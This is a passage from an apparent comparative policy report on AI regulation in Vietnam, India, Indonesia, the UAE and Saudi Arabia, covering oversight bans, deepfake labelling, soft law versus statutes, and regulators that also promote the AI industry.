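Other bans protect the law's own safeguards. Companies may not hide information that they have to disclose, remove mandatory labels or use research and testing as cover for illegal acts. No one may obstruct, disable or falsify the mechanisms by which people supervise and control an AI system. A hospital manager who switched off the robot's stop function to treat more patients in a day would violate this ban. Vietnam is stricter here than the EU Act, which requires oversight of high-risk systems but does not list its removal among the banned practices.

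It is less clear whether this ban protects patients from the triage software. The ban covers oversight mechanisms "as prescribed in this Law", and the specific duty to build them applies to high-risk systems. However, Article 4 sets out a principle for all AI that people must keep control of a system's decisions. A prosecutor would probably have to rely on that principle if a manager stopped nurses from overriding the queue.

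### Labels

Article 11 divides the labelling duties between providers and deployers. If a system talks to people, its provider must design it so that users know they are dealing with AI. Providers must also put machine-readable marks, such as metadata or a digital watermark, in the audio, images and video that their systems generate. Deployers must tell the public when AI-made content, including text, could mislead people about whether events or persons are real. They must also attach an easily recognisable label to deepfakes that imitate real people or recreate real events.

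If the hospital published a video in which a doctor's cloned voice explained the triage app, it would have to label the video. It could show the same video to its own staff without a label, because the decree exempts internal use. The decree also exempts technical editing, some text processing and controlled research. Deployers choose the format of the label, subject to the ministry's technical guidance. The duties follow the EU Act's transparency rules closely. VCI Legal reports that they applied from 1 May 2026 without a grace period, although MLex found that the Government released the decree only on 7 May.

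### Weak points

Vietnam relies on providers to classify their own systems. Providers are legally responsible for the accuracy of the classification, and officials can order a new one or suspend a system after a dishonest declaration. Mistakes are hard to find because a company that wrongly chooses "low-risk" files nothing, so the ministry has no record to check until somebody complains or gets hurt. EU providers also classify their own systems, but a provider that claims an exception for a use on the EU's high-risk list has to document its reasons.

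The exclusions for internal use widen this gap. They cover some office tools and back-end processing, as well as systems that never face the public. Many of these systems are harmless, and requiring a notification for every spell-checker would be wasteful. But a company's internal software can also rank job applicants or choose which employees to dismiss, and the people affected never interact with it and may not know that it exists. Decision 33 includes the absence of an exclusion among its criteria for high risk, so an operator might try to argue that a listed system is not high-risk.

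The rules on disclosure are harder to reconcile. Under Article 14, a provider's duty to explain a high-risk system to the authorities does not cover source code, detailed algorithms, parameters or trade secrets. But Article 28 requires companies under inspection to hand over logs, training data and whatever else inspectors need to find the cause of an incident. Article 31 requires officials to keep the material they receive confidential, and its examples include source code and algorithms. The drafters evidently expected officials to hold some code, even though Article 14 does not require companies to disclose it.

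On the most workable reading, inspectors can demand training data but generally not source code. That would be enough for many investigations. To learn why the triage software underrated a woman's heart attack, an inspector would want to know how many women with heart attacks were in the training data and to run test cases through the software. The code alone would explain much less. But a company could claim that its training data is a trade secret, and Article 28 makes disclosure subject to intellectual property law. The EU Act gives authorities full access to training data and, under strict conditions, to the source code of high-risk systems.

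Foreign suppliers also make investigations harder. The triage company may have built its product on a foreign firm's model without seeing the data used to build it. The decree limits the dossier to information within the provider's lawful access and control. That is reasonable for paperwork, but inspectors would have to get the rest from a developer that may have no office in Vietnam.

### Enforcement so far

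Companies with systems in use before the law took effect had to file a transition notice and plan through the portal by the end of June, Viet An Law reports. But the portal opened only on 28 August, according to *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), an article in the Government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. Officials would therefore find it hard to punish anyone for missing the June deadline.

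No penalty under the AI law appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is some evidence that authorities have not imposed any, because Article 28 requires them to publish sanctions and the new portal has a section for them. It is little evidence of how strict they will be, since no listed system has to meet the high-risk duties before March 2027. The bans, incident reporting duties and labelling rules for new content already apply, so their enforcement can be judged first.

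Decree 142 also contains no schedule of fines, according to *Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP AI Law Compliance*, a page by AesirX, which sells compliance software. Article 29 of the statute provides for administrative sanctions and criminal liability but leaves the details of the former to the Government. The EU Act, by comparison, fines banned practices up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Until Vietnam sets its own amounts, the authorities' clearest power over a company is to suspend or recall its system. That may worry a robot maker far more than a supplier whose software the authorities never knew about.

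## Guidelines and executive rules in place of a statute: India and Indonesia

India and Indonesia have no AI statute like Vietnam's and rely instead on guidelines, on drafts that still lack a president's signature, and on rules that ministries have made under older laws. If the maker of the Hanoi triage software sold it in Delhi or Jakarta in December 2026, no AI-specific rule would require it to assess the software, keep logs or report a death. In India, however, a social network that carried a faked video of one of the hospital's doctors might have only hours to remove it.

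### India's seven principles

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) appointed a drafting committee in July 2025 and published the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November. The committee adapted its seven principles, which it calls *sutras*, from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. They are trust as the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandability by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

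"Innovation over Restraint" applies only when other things are equal, which they seldom are, so the principle matters most when officials lack evidence. If nobody knows how often the triage software underrates heart attacks, an official who follows the principle would probably let hospitals use it until harm appears. A conformity assessment before launch would instead put the burden of proof on the company. The Indian committee also advised regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes".

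### Why the committee advised against a law

In the guidelines, the committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", mainly because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime already cover many of the risks. Each sector's regulator would therefore regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The committee also mentioned limited regulatory capacity and the lack of a lead regulator for new technologies. It named growth, inclusive development and competitiveness as the primary goal for now.

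The claim about existing laws is the weakest part of this case, because most of those laws apply after the harm has occurred. A patient in Delhi might sue under consumer law if triage software missed her heart attack, but that law does not require anyone to test the software on women before nurses rely on it. India's medical device rules may fill some of that gap for hospitals, but they do not protect job applicants rejected by software. The government's summary, from the Press Information Bureau, describes an "urgent need" to review the law for gaps, including liability and the use of personal data to train models. The committee therefore advised against a new law before anyone had finished checking whether the existing ones were enough.

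It did leave room for voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matures, with sector regulators enforcing them. The action plan lists new laws among its long-term steps.

### The new bodies

The committee proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it. An AI Safety Institute supplies technical research. Bodies such as the central bank and the securities regulator keep their enforcement powers, so the Governance Group would not rule on individual companies.

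The committee also wanted a national database of AI incidents, to which several bodies would contribute reports. The database is meant to base India's risk classes on evidence of harm within the country, because European categories may not match what goes wrong in Indian clinics or welfare offices. This is sensible, but the government wants evidence of harm before it imposes duties, and companies have little reason to supply that evidence without a duty to report. The action plan schedules the risk framework for the short term and the working database for the medium term, so officials would have to design the framework without the database.

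By late 2026 the coordinating body seems to be the only new one with any visible activity. In April, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that a newly formed AI Governance and Economic Group planned to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models and chatbots. The group's name and role suggest that it is the proposed Governance Group with an economic brief added, although the government may have meant it as a separate body. Neither the expert committee nor the incident database appears to have published anything by early December.

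### What a guideline can compel

As soft law, the guidelines cannot compel companies to act, and the Press Information Bureau concedes that companies need "meaningful pressure to comply". Some of the committee's recommendations are worded as requirements, such as mandating human oversight in sensitive sectors, but a regulator or Parliament would have to issue the mandate.

Guidelines can gain force indirectly. The central bank could make a principle a condition for the banks it supervises, or a hospital could write one into its contract with a software supplier. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care might also consider the government's advice. All of these depend on somebody else choosing to act. A company that sells triage software to a clinic with no lawyer and no interested regulator could ignore all seven principles without breaking a law.

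### India's binding rules on synthetic media

India has binding rules on AI-generated content. The ministry announced amendments to the Information Technology Rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February. They are binding because the Information Technology Act of 2000 gives the executive the power to make such rules.

The amended rules cover computer-generated or computer-altered audio, images and video that realistically depict a person or event. They exclude plain text and routine editing, such as colour correction. A service that lets people make such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that helps trace its origin. It must also prevent users from removing the label and use technical measures against certain unlawful content, including child sexual abuse material and forged documents.

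Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must also ask each user whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the upload if it is synthetic. If a user uploads a deepfake of a doctor recommending a false cure and declares it genuine, the platform cannot simply rely on that declaration.

The amendments also shortened the deadlines for removing content and handling complaints:

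| What the platform receives | Earlier deadline | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or government notice to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about intimate images or impersonation, including altered pictures | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A request to remove most other kinds of prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

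These deadlines apply to all content, whether or not AI made it. A platform that fails in its duties can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection that normally stops courts from holding it responsible for what users post. Platforms have a strong reason to comply, because a large network without this protection could face claims over a great many posts.

Cutting the removal deadline from a day to two hours is a real improvement for someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic video. The three-hour deadline for government notices is harder to defend. It gives a platform little time to check whether a notice is lawful, and deleting a lawful post harms the platform far less than losing safe harbour. Officials could use the deadline to get a satirical video of a minister removed quickly.

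The ministry's rules must stay within the parent Act and the constitution. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an earlier amendment that let a government unit label news about the government as false. The 2026 rules apply to intermediaries, which are services that store or carry other people's content, so they do not cover a bank that scores loan applicants or a hospital that ranks patients. It is less clear whether the company behind a language model counts as an intermediary, and the drafting committee wanted the law to classify such companies better.

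India's binding law on AI therefore covers what people see online, while software that makes decisions about them remains mostly under guidelines. This makes India a less attractive regulatory haven for a deepfake service than for a company selling untested recruitment software.

### India's move towards a statute

The Indian government changed its position within a year. On 8 October 2026 the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper would form the basis of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Such a framework pairs legal duties with technical tools that help enforce them, such as watermarks that show where an image came from. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) lists AI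 safety, deepfakes and harm to users among the paper's themes. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) adds skills and inclusion, which are more common in an industrial strategy than in a safety law.

Vaishnaw went further on 23 October and said that the risks of AI now warrant a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*. But on 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry had missed its date for the consultation paper and attributed the delay to progress in advanced models. Officials may be widening the paper to cover frontier models, which would make the delay worthwhile, or they may simply have run late.

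A statute can take years to follow a consultation paper. India published the first draft of its data protection bill in 2018, enacted the law in 2023 and issued the implementing rules only in November 2025. An AI law could move faster if the minister wants it to, but for now a company planning to work in India has the guidelines, the older laws and the rules on synthetic media to consider.

### Indonesia's two drafts

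Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs has drafted two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one on a national AI roadmap. They would replace an approach that rests mainly on a non-binding 2023 ministerial circular.

An Indonesian presidential regulation ranks below a statute. It can direct ministries and regional governments and set duties for companies within the limits of existing law. It cannot create crimes, because the country's law on lawmaking reserves criminal penalties for statutes and regional regulations. A president can therefore order the health ministry to supervise triage software far more easily than punish the company that sells it.

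The ethics draft of 27 January 2026 sorts AI by risk, and a legal commentary on Mondaq goes through it article by article. Its three levels are unacceptable, high and low:

| Risk level | Test | Examples or areas in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Threatens users' safety and human rights | Social scoring that decides access to services; live face recognition in public without a legal basis |
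| High | Uses sensitive personal data, or may significantly affect rights, safety or essential services | Health, employment, education, law enforcement, access to finance |
| Low | Little or no threat to rights or public safety | A chatbot that gives office hours; product recommendations in an online shop |

As written, the draft covers more than Vietnam's list of 46 systems. Triage software would be high-risk because it uses health data, and so would software that chooses job applicants, which Vietnam's list omits. The draft also covers social scoring, whereas Vietnam's legislators dropped a ban on it. The draft may be too broad, since a clinic's harmless appointment reminder could count as high-risk merely for using health records. The entry on face recognition restricts the state less than it first appears to, because the police could avoid it by obtaining a legal basis.

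A high-risk label has much lighter consequences than in Vietnam. Ministries and "sector actors" must monitor how companies follow the ethical principles. They may use companies' own assessments, regular reports from sector ministries, and a shared monitoring system that the draft does not describe in detail. The draft contains no full licensing or sanctions regime. National defence, security and non-commercial research are exempt from the monitoring rules if they comply with other laws.

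Complaints about incidents go to a ministry, which may pass them to the company. The ministry hears of an incident only if someone complains, and a woman in a Jakarta waiting room may never learn that software put her at the back of the queue. Vietnam requires companies to report serious incidents themselves.

Ministries and sector actors would also have two years to prepare, until December 2028 if the president signed the draft in December 2026. The draft provides for a National AI Ethics Forum, where officials, companies, academics and civil society could discuss how to apply the principles.

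### The roadmap and its risks

The draft roadmap is mainly about spreading AI through the government. It sets out how ministries and regional governments should adopt the technology from 2026 to 2029 to promote economic growth, with a focus on the president's priority programmes (Widianto, 2026, *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs*). One of these is a $15 billion free meals programme. *Consolidation Without Completion* (Noer and Putra, 2026) describes plans to use AI to design local menus, monitor kitchen hygiene and decide which poor households qualify for cash transfers.

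The cash transfers carry the greatest risk. Noer and Putra, of the Center for Digital Society at Universitas Gadjah Mada, compare them with Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, in which an automated system averaged people's incomes and wrongly told welfare recipients with irregular hours that they owed money. A food seller in Surabaya whose earnings vary from week to week could face the same kind of error. A system that decides on such payments would almost certainly be high-risk under the ethics draft.

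The timing makes this worse. A presidential regulation is strongest when it directs the government's own agencies, so the roadmap could speed up the use of AI in welfare as soon as it takes effect, while the ethics draft would allow two years of preparation. Officials could reduce the risk by applying the draft's safeguards to welfare decisions first, but they would need the skills, and Noer and Putra find that training for civil servants is sporadic.

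### Have the regulations been signed?

President Prabowo Subianto does not appear to have signed either regulation by early December 2026. In June, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) reported that the ministry had sent both drafts to the State Secretariat, which prepares documents for the president. In July, Noer and Putra still expected enactment by the end of the year, provided ministries could agree.

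Since then, officials have described the work as unfinished. In September the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, said that the government was preparing the ethics rules. On 20 October, *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (Wicaksono, 2026) reported that both texts were still in preparation, and at the end of the month *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (Antara News, 2026) reported that the government was still "formulating" them. On 17 November a senior member of parliament said that Indonesia had no specific AI rules yet. The roadmap has also slipped. The white paper covered 2025 to 2029, but the draft regulation starts in 2026, which is nearly over.

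Noer and Putra blame the delay on slow coordination between ministries and long consultations, since some provisions cover areas that other ministries control. Pressure from large American technology companies, which Juwita's headline mentions, may also have slowed the drafts, but the headline doesn't establish that it did. The minister, Meutya Hafid, has been open about the industry's role. In October she insisted that neither foreign countries nor technology companies should set the pace of Indonesia's AI development, and at the same event she promised "predictable regulations" and pointed to the government's many consultations with technology companies, according to Sudrajat (2026), in *Menkomdigi Ungkap Indonesia Harus Tentukan Kecepatan Pengembangan “AI” Secara Berdaulat*.

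Noer and Putra warned that drafts written in 2025 could leave gaps around AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In November the ministry was already preparing rules against cyberattacks by such agents, according to CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026).

Until the president signs, Indonesia applies its law on electronic transactions and its 2022 data protection law. These laws have some force. In 2025 the government blocked World App, which paid people for eye scans, and in January 2026 it temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok. Blocking works on consumer apps that many people can see, but it is a poor tool for hospital software, because a sudden block could hurt the patients it was meant to protect.

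### A later law

Even once signed, the presidential regulation would leave much to other ministries. Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026) quotes Hafid's description of the regulation as a "broad umbrella" under which each sector is welcome to write its own rules. She named ten priority areas, including health, education, finance and food security. The health ministry could impose firm duties on hospitals, for example, but a ministry with other priorities could write no rules, leaving its sector with only the general principles.

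Indonesia's parliament may eventually pass a statute. On 17 November its Commission I, which deals with defence and communications, proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme (Putra 2026, *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*, Merdeka). Dave Laksono, the commission's deputy chair, called the need urgent and said that Indonesia had fallen behind Malaysia and Singapore. Singapore, however, relies mostly on voluntary frameworks. Bob Hasan, who chairs the body that sets the programme, wanted an academic paper first, the background study that normally accompanies an Indonesian bill. Without one, he said, the bill would go on the medium-term list. The commission is still working on bills about cybersecurity and broadcasting, so a statute before 2028 looks unlikely.

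### Is soft law enough?

Supporters of soft law argue that AI rules have to change quickly. Patria told a seminar in September that the roadmap covers only a few years because a ten-year policy might not let regulators change course fast enough, according to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026). He argued that even the developers of generative AI had not foreseen all its consequences.

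The argument from capacity is more persuasive. Noer and Putra think Indonesia could hardly carry out a strict, punitive regime now. Its regulators are still learning to oversee AI, and the country depends heavily on foreign tools and cloud services that its courts and officials cannot easily reach. India's drafting committee made a similar point about its own regulators. A strict law that nobody enforces could even do harm if careful companies pay to comply and careless ones undercut them.

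*Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026), a September editorial in The Jakarta Post, takes the opposite view, arguing that executive orders and administrative decrees alone are "fundamentally insufficient" for a technology with such large consequences.

There is a good case that a statute allows flexibility, because a country can have one and still adjust the details quickly, as Vietnam can with its high-risk list. India's ministry could bring in its synthetic media rules within ten days because a statute already gave it the power. Soft law has not been quick in Indonesia, where the ethics draft has waited more than ten months for a signature since its January version. Vietnam went from a public draft to a statute and its main decree in about eight months.

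Limited regulatory capacity is a stronger argument against some statutory duties than others. Checking every high-risk system before launch takes many trained inspectors. Requiring companies to report deaths and serious injuries takes far fewer, and it would give officials in Delhi and Jakarta evidence they lack. Guidelines also don't solve the problem of foreign suppliers, who can ignore them. A statute can at least require these suppliers to name a local contact, as Vietnam's does for high-risk systems.

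A statute is also harder to undo. A president can withdraw a regulation without asking parliament, and a ministry can quickly rewrite its guidelines. Hafid has promised companies predictable rules, and a short statute with a few firm duties would give them and their customers more predictability than a long list of principles.

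## Regulators that also promote the industry

Firm legal duties protect people only if somebody enforces them. In the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, the body closest to that job also has to make the AI industry grow. An official there might have to decide whether to suspend triage software that ranked a woman with a heart attack too low. Suspending it might save other patients, though nobody could identify them. It would also anger a supplier that the agency worked to attract, and remove a system from the adoption figures that the agency reports to the cabinet. Even an honest official may lean towards waiting, because the agency's targets include growth but not accidents prevented.

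### The UAE's new authority

The UAE's prime minister announced the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data on 14 June 2026. It merges the government's AI office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator, and the Emirates Data Office, which was supposed to enforce data protection. According to Ata's *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (2026), the Authority reports to the Cabinet, and its head is Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI and the digital economy.

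Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government* lists six responsibilities for the new Authority. One is to lead the AI strategy and raise AI's contribution to GDP. Others are to propose legislation, design digital government services and manage federal data platforms. GovConExec's *UAE Establishes Federal AI & Data Authority* adds that the Authority will set compliance standards for federal bodies. It will therefore help write the rules, build some of the systems they cover and check whether ministries follow them.

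It is uncertain how much power the UAE's new federal authority for AI and data has over private companies. According to the law firm Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, much depends on whether the authority's formal mandate includes rulemaking, supervision or enforcement.

### Principles for companies, and a health law still in draft

The UAE has no general AI statute for the Authority to enforce. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, another law firm, lists an ethics guide from 2022, a 2023 guideline on AI in government services, and a central bank guidance note for financial institutions from February 2026. A national charter adds twelve principles, including safety, privacy and human oversight. On safety, the official summary, the UAE government's *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, only encourages modifying or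 removing risky systems. Another principle calls for global leadership in technology, and the expected outcomes include attracting investment. The charter both promotes AI and urges caution, but it is soft law and therefore not binding.

Health may be the first sector to get binding rules written for AI. In May 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in health, but not the law itself. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* says the law will cover licensing and accreditation, safety standards, legal liability and patients' rights.

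UAE federal law currently protects patients' records more firmly than it protects patients from faulty software. Unauthorised use or disclosure of medical records carries at least six months in prison and a fine of AED 20,000 to AED 100,000 (about $5,400 to $27,000), according to the International Bar Association's *How is AI in healthcare being regulated in the UAE?*. No federal AI law yet requires anyone to test AI software that reads those records. The health authorities of Dubai and Abu Dhabi have their own AI policies that partly fill this gap.

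### A data protection law without enforcement

The UAE's data protection law took effect on 2 January 2022, but many of its duties depend on executive regulations that the government had still not issued by June 2026. Their absence limits what the law can do. Article 9 of the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) requires a company to report a data breach within a period set by those regulations, so without them there is no deadline. Article 10 requires a data protection officer for companies that handle a "large volume" of sensitive data, an amount the regulations are also supposed to define.

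The regulator never became fully operational either, according to Morgan Lewis. It was quite strong on paper. The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law of 2021 Establishing of the Emirates Data Office* (2021) attached the office to the Cabinet but gave it "financial and administrative independence", an annual budget and the power to investigate. Its tasks have now passed to an Authority led by the minister responsible for AI. That may finally produce some enforcement, but a working independent office would have been better placed to act against a company that the government favoured.

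Companies in the country's two main financial free zones, in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, face stricter supervision. Each zone has its own data protection commissioner, and Morgan Lewis finds that both issue decisions and impose sanctions. In the Dubai zone, people can also demand human review of a decision with serious consequences that software made alone. The zones exist to attract finance companies, so their record is evidence that a body promoting an industry can enforce rules when the companies it wants to attract value them. International banks probably do value data protection rules because their foreign clients and home regulators expect them, but a company selling cheap recruitment software may have no customers who do.

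### The decree-law on AI in federal bodies

The UAE's newest binding rules on AI are in a federal decree-law, reported by newspapers on 8 December 2026, on the use of AI systems in federal bodies. Alongside its restrictions, the law lets these bodies use AI to exercise their powers and make decisions without first amending each law that governs them, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026). The government needs that permission for its plan, announced in spring 2026, to move half of its services and operations to AI agents within two years.

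Suppose a federal ministry uses such a system to process work permits. The decree-law attaches several conditions:

- **Risk assessment.** The ministry must assess and classify the risks, and check that the system suits the procedure, both before and during use.
- **Official discretion.** The system may analyse an application and recommend an outcome, but it may not take over a choice that the law leaves to officials, such as whether a late applicant deserves an exception.
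- **Human review.** People must oversee the results to a degree that fits the risk and the system's independence. For a routine renewal, the Cabinet's controls might allow officials to check only a sample.
- **Disclosure.** If AI played a substantial part in preparing a decision with legal effect on a particular person, the ministry must tell that person, subject to secrecy and security.
- **Appeals.** Existing rights to object or appeal remain. The decree-law does not seem to create new ones.

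The decree-law's scope is narrower than these conditions suggest. It excludes private companies and free zones, although it covers contractors who carry out government tasks and lets the Cabinet extend it to some regulated professions. It applies to federal bodies, so the governments of Dubai and Abu Dhabi, which run many public services, appear to be outside it. It also excludes systems that only generate content, analyse information or make suggestions and cannot act on their own. An official who asks a chatbot whether to refuse a permit and copies its answer is probably using an excluded system. The applicant would have no right under the decree-law to learn what happened. Vietnam's high-risk list has a similar weakness, since many systems no longer count as high-risk if an employee approves each result.

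Neither Al Bayan nor Al Amir's *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (2026) mentions any penalties. If there are none, a ministry that hid AI's role in a decision would risk little beyond internal discipline or a challenge to that decision. Much of the human review also depends on general controls that the Cabinet has yet to issue, and the data protection law shows that this can take a long time.

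The Cabinet is the main promoter of government AI, but it also sets the limits and will decide how much human review its own plans require. It set the framework for the 50 percent target and approved a national platform for AI assistants. One of these assistants, Mira, is due to reach the public in March 2027. An AI system has also been an advisory member of the Cabinet since January 2026, under a decision announced in 2025.

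### Saudi Arabia and Vietnam

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, combines the two roles more completely. *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), a report by the consultancy DGA Group, describes three agencies under it: one writes data rules, one operates national data infrastructure, and one promotes AI research and deployment. SDAIA's 2030 targets include a place among the world's top 15 AI nations and 20,000 trained specialists.

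In 2026 SDAIA worked on both regulating and promoting AI. From April to June it consulted on a Responsible AI Policy with risk tiers, system registration and audits for both government and companies. In June it issued a policy that lets government bodies earn money from data products, though not from selling raw data. Its draft AI-First Policy, open for comment until 28 July, would make AI the default consideration for public services. The body that protects Saudis' personal data is therefore also helping the state earn revenue from data. The data protection law formally takes precedence over the monetisation policy, but it is not obvious which aim wins in practice when they conflict.

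Yet SDAIA had announced 48 enforcement decisions by mid-January 2026, 16 months after the data protection law became fully enforceable, according to Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026). Committees with fixed terms decide the cases and can fine a company up to SAR 5 million (about $1.3 million), or twice that for repeat violations. A company has only five days to answer a notification, but it can appeal to a court within 60 days of hearing the decision. SDAIA brings the cases and the committees judge them, but the separation is only partial because the committees are part of SDAIA, which also wrote their rules of procedure.

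The 48 decisions are good evidence that a regulator that also promotes AI can act against companies, but weaker evidence that it would act against the state's own AI projects, such as those of HUMAIN, the AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. According to Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties* (2024), the law allowed for a change of enforcer after two years, and the likely successor was the National Data Management Office. That office is one of SDAIA's three agencies, so a transfer would have changed little.

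In Vietnam, Article 30 of the AI law makes the Ministry of Science and Technology the lead agency for AI. The article also lists the state's duties, which include writing strategies, developing infrastructure, inspecting companies and punishing violations. Under the implementation plan, the ministry is to set up the National AI Development Fund in 2026 and 2027 and run the AI portal, according to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*. Article 22 of the law, in LuatVietnam's translation, allows the fund to accept risks in science and innovation. This is normal for a research fund, but if the fund backs a startup whose diagnostic software injures patients, the ministry that set up the fund may have to decide whether to suspend the product.

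Combining regulation with promotion has one clear benefit in Vietnam. Article 25 promises startups and small companies free self-assessment tools and help paying for conformity assessments, so the government can spend industrial subsidies on safety checks. A separate safety regulator would probably have less money to offer.

| Body | Work that promotes AI | Work that supervises AI or data | Known enforcement |
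|---|---|---|---|
| UAE Federal Authority | Raising AI's share of GDP, designing digital services | Proposing laws, setting standards for federal bodies | None; powers over companies unclear |
| Saudi SDAIA | Attracting investment, training specialists, supporting startups | Enforcing data protection, drafting AI rules | 48 data protection decisions by January 2026 |
| Vietnam's science ministry | Setting up the AI fund, updating the national strategy | Receiving notifications and incident reports, inspecting providers | No published penalty under the AI law |

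India has less of this conflict on paper, because its AI Governance Group coordinates policy while sector regulators keep the power to enforce.

### Who oversees the state

Governments in these countries are among the largest users of AI, and their AI laws are weakest when the state is the user. Article 1 of Vietnam's law excludes AI activities that serve "exclusively" national defence, security and cipher work. The EU AI Act has a similar exclusion for military and national security uses, but it covers ordinary policing. Security and policing are harder to separate in Vietnam, where the Ministry of Public Security handles both state security and everyday crime.

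The word "exclusively" should keep systems with more than one purpose under the AI law, such as a camera network that issues traffic fines and also tracks dissidents. But the science ministry might not know about the tracking, though the police would. The Ministry of Public Security is also responsible for the infrastructure and data security of the National Data Centre, which will hold the national AI database. The science ministry would need unusual political support to inspect the centre.

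The UAE's data protection law has a much broader exemption, which covers government data, government bodies that process personal data, and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. The new decree-law closes part of this gap by requiring federal bodies to limit AI systems' access to data to authorised purposes and to prevent unauthorised disclosure. The press accounts do not make clear whether the decree-law covers the security services. Saudi Arabia's data protection law does cover public bodies, but SDAIA runs much of the government's data infrastructure and would have to investigate some of its own systems.

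Article 27 of Vietnam's AI law requires public bodies to publish impact reports, which offer a different kind of check. But a public hospital writes its own report, and the article does not require an outside body to approve it. The hospital's managers have little reason to record that nurses rarely override the software. The reports will therefore help mainly if outsiders read them, test them against experience and can complain. A security agency would not have to write a report for a system that falls under Article 1.

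Where regulators also promote the industry, much of the job of holding them to account falls to courts, journalists and civil society. Vietnam's Communist Party leads the courts as well as the ministries, and the state controls the press. Under the UAE's 2021 law against rumours and cybercrime, spreading false news online can bring at least a year in prison. A journalist who reported that a ministry's AI had wrongly cancelled work permits would have to be very sure of the facts, most of which the ministry holds. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no AI case law in the UAE, either on the mainland or in the two financial free zones.

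India and Indonesia have weaker AI rules but stronger outside checks. The Bombay High Court struck down the Indian government's fact-checking unit, and in 2020 an administrative court in Jakarta ruled that the government had broken the law by cutting off the internet in Papua. Indonesian academics could publicly compare their government's welfare plans with Australia's Robodebt scandal. A modest duty to disclose might protect people better in Indonesia than more safeguards would in Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates, because people in Indonesia are free to use what the government discloses.

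### One strong body or two

Morgan Lewis argues that regulation and commercial growth are not competing objectives, and that merging the UAE's three bodies ends the fragmentation that had left enforcement unclear. The argument has some merit. A government with few AI specialists may not be able to staff two competent agencies, and officials who build AI systems understand how they fail. A single body also can't blame another for a missing rule. The strongest evidence is that Saudi Arabia gave enforcement to a powerful body that also promotes the industry, which issued 48 decisions, while the independent office created by the neighbouring UAE issued none.

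Speed in writing rules is a weaker argument. The UAE government said in 2025 that AI would speed up its legislative process by up to 70 percent, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*. But slow drafting is not why its data protection law stalled, since the government had more than four years to issue the missing regulations.

Other industries also began with one strong body, which several governments later split. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed commercial nuclear power. Critics believed that it neglected reactor safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Federal Aviation Administration had a legal duty to promote air commerce as well as keep it safe. Congress removed the promotional duty in 1996, a few months after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people.

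Japan's experience is closer to that of the growth-driven states. Its nuclear safety agency was part of a ministry that also promoted nuclear power. That ministry had succeeded MITI, the model for Johnson's developmental state. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a parliamentary commission concluded that the operators had captured their regulators. In 2012, Japan moved nuclear regulation to a new authority outside the ministry.

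Combined bodies helped these industries grow quickly, and accidents continued after the roles were separated. The Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979, and a presidential commission found traces of the old promotional attitude in the new regulator. The aviation agency had lost its promotional duty more than 20 years before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, but it had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. A separate regulator still needs enough staff to check the industry's claims and a government that will accept unfavorable findings. New agencies in the UAE or Vietnam would answer to the same leaders as the old ones.

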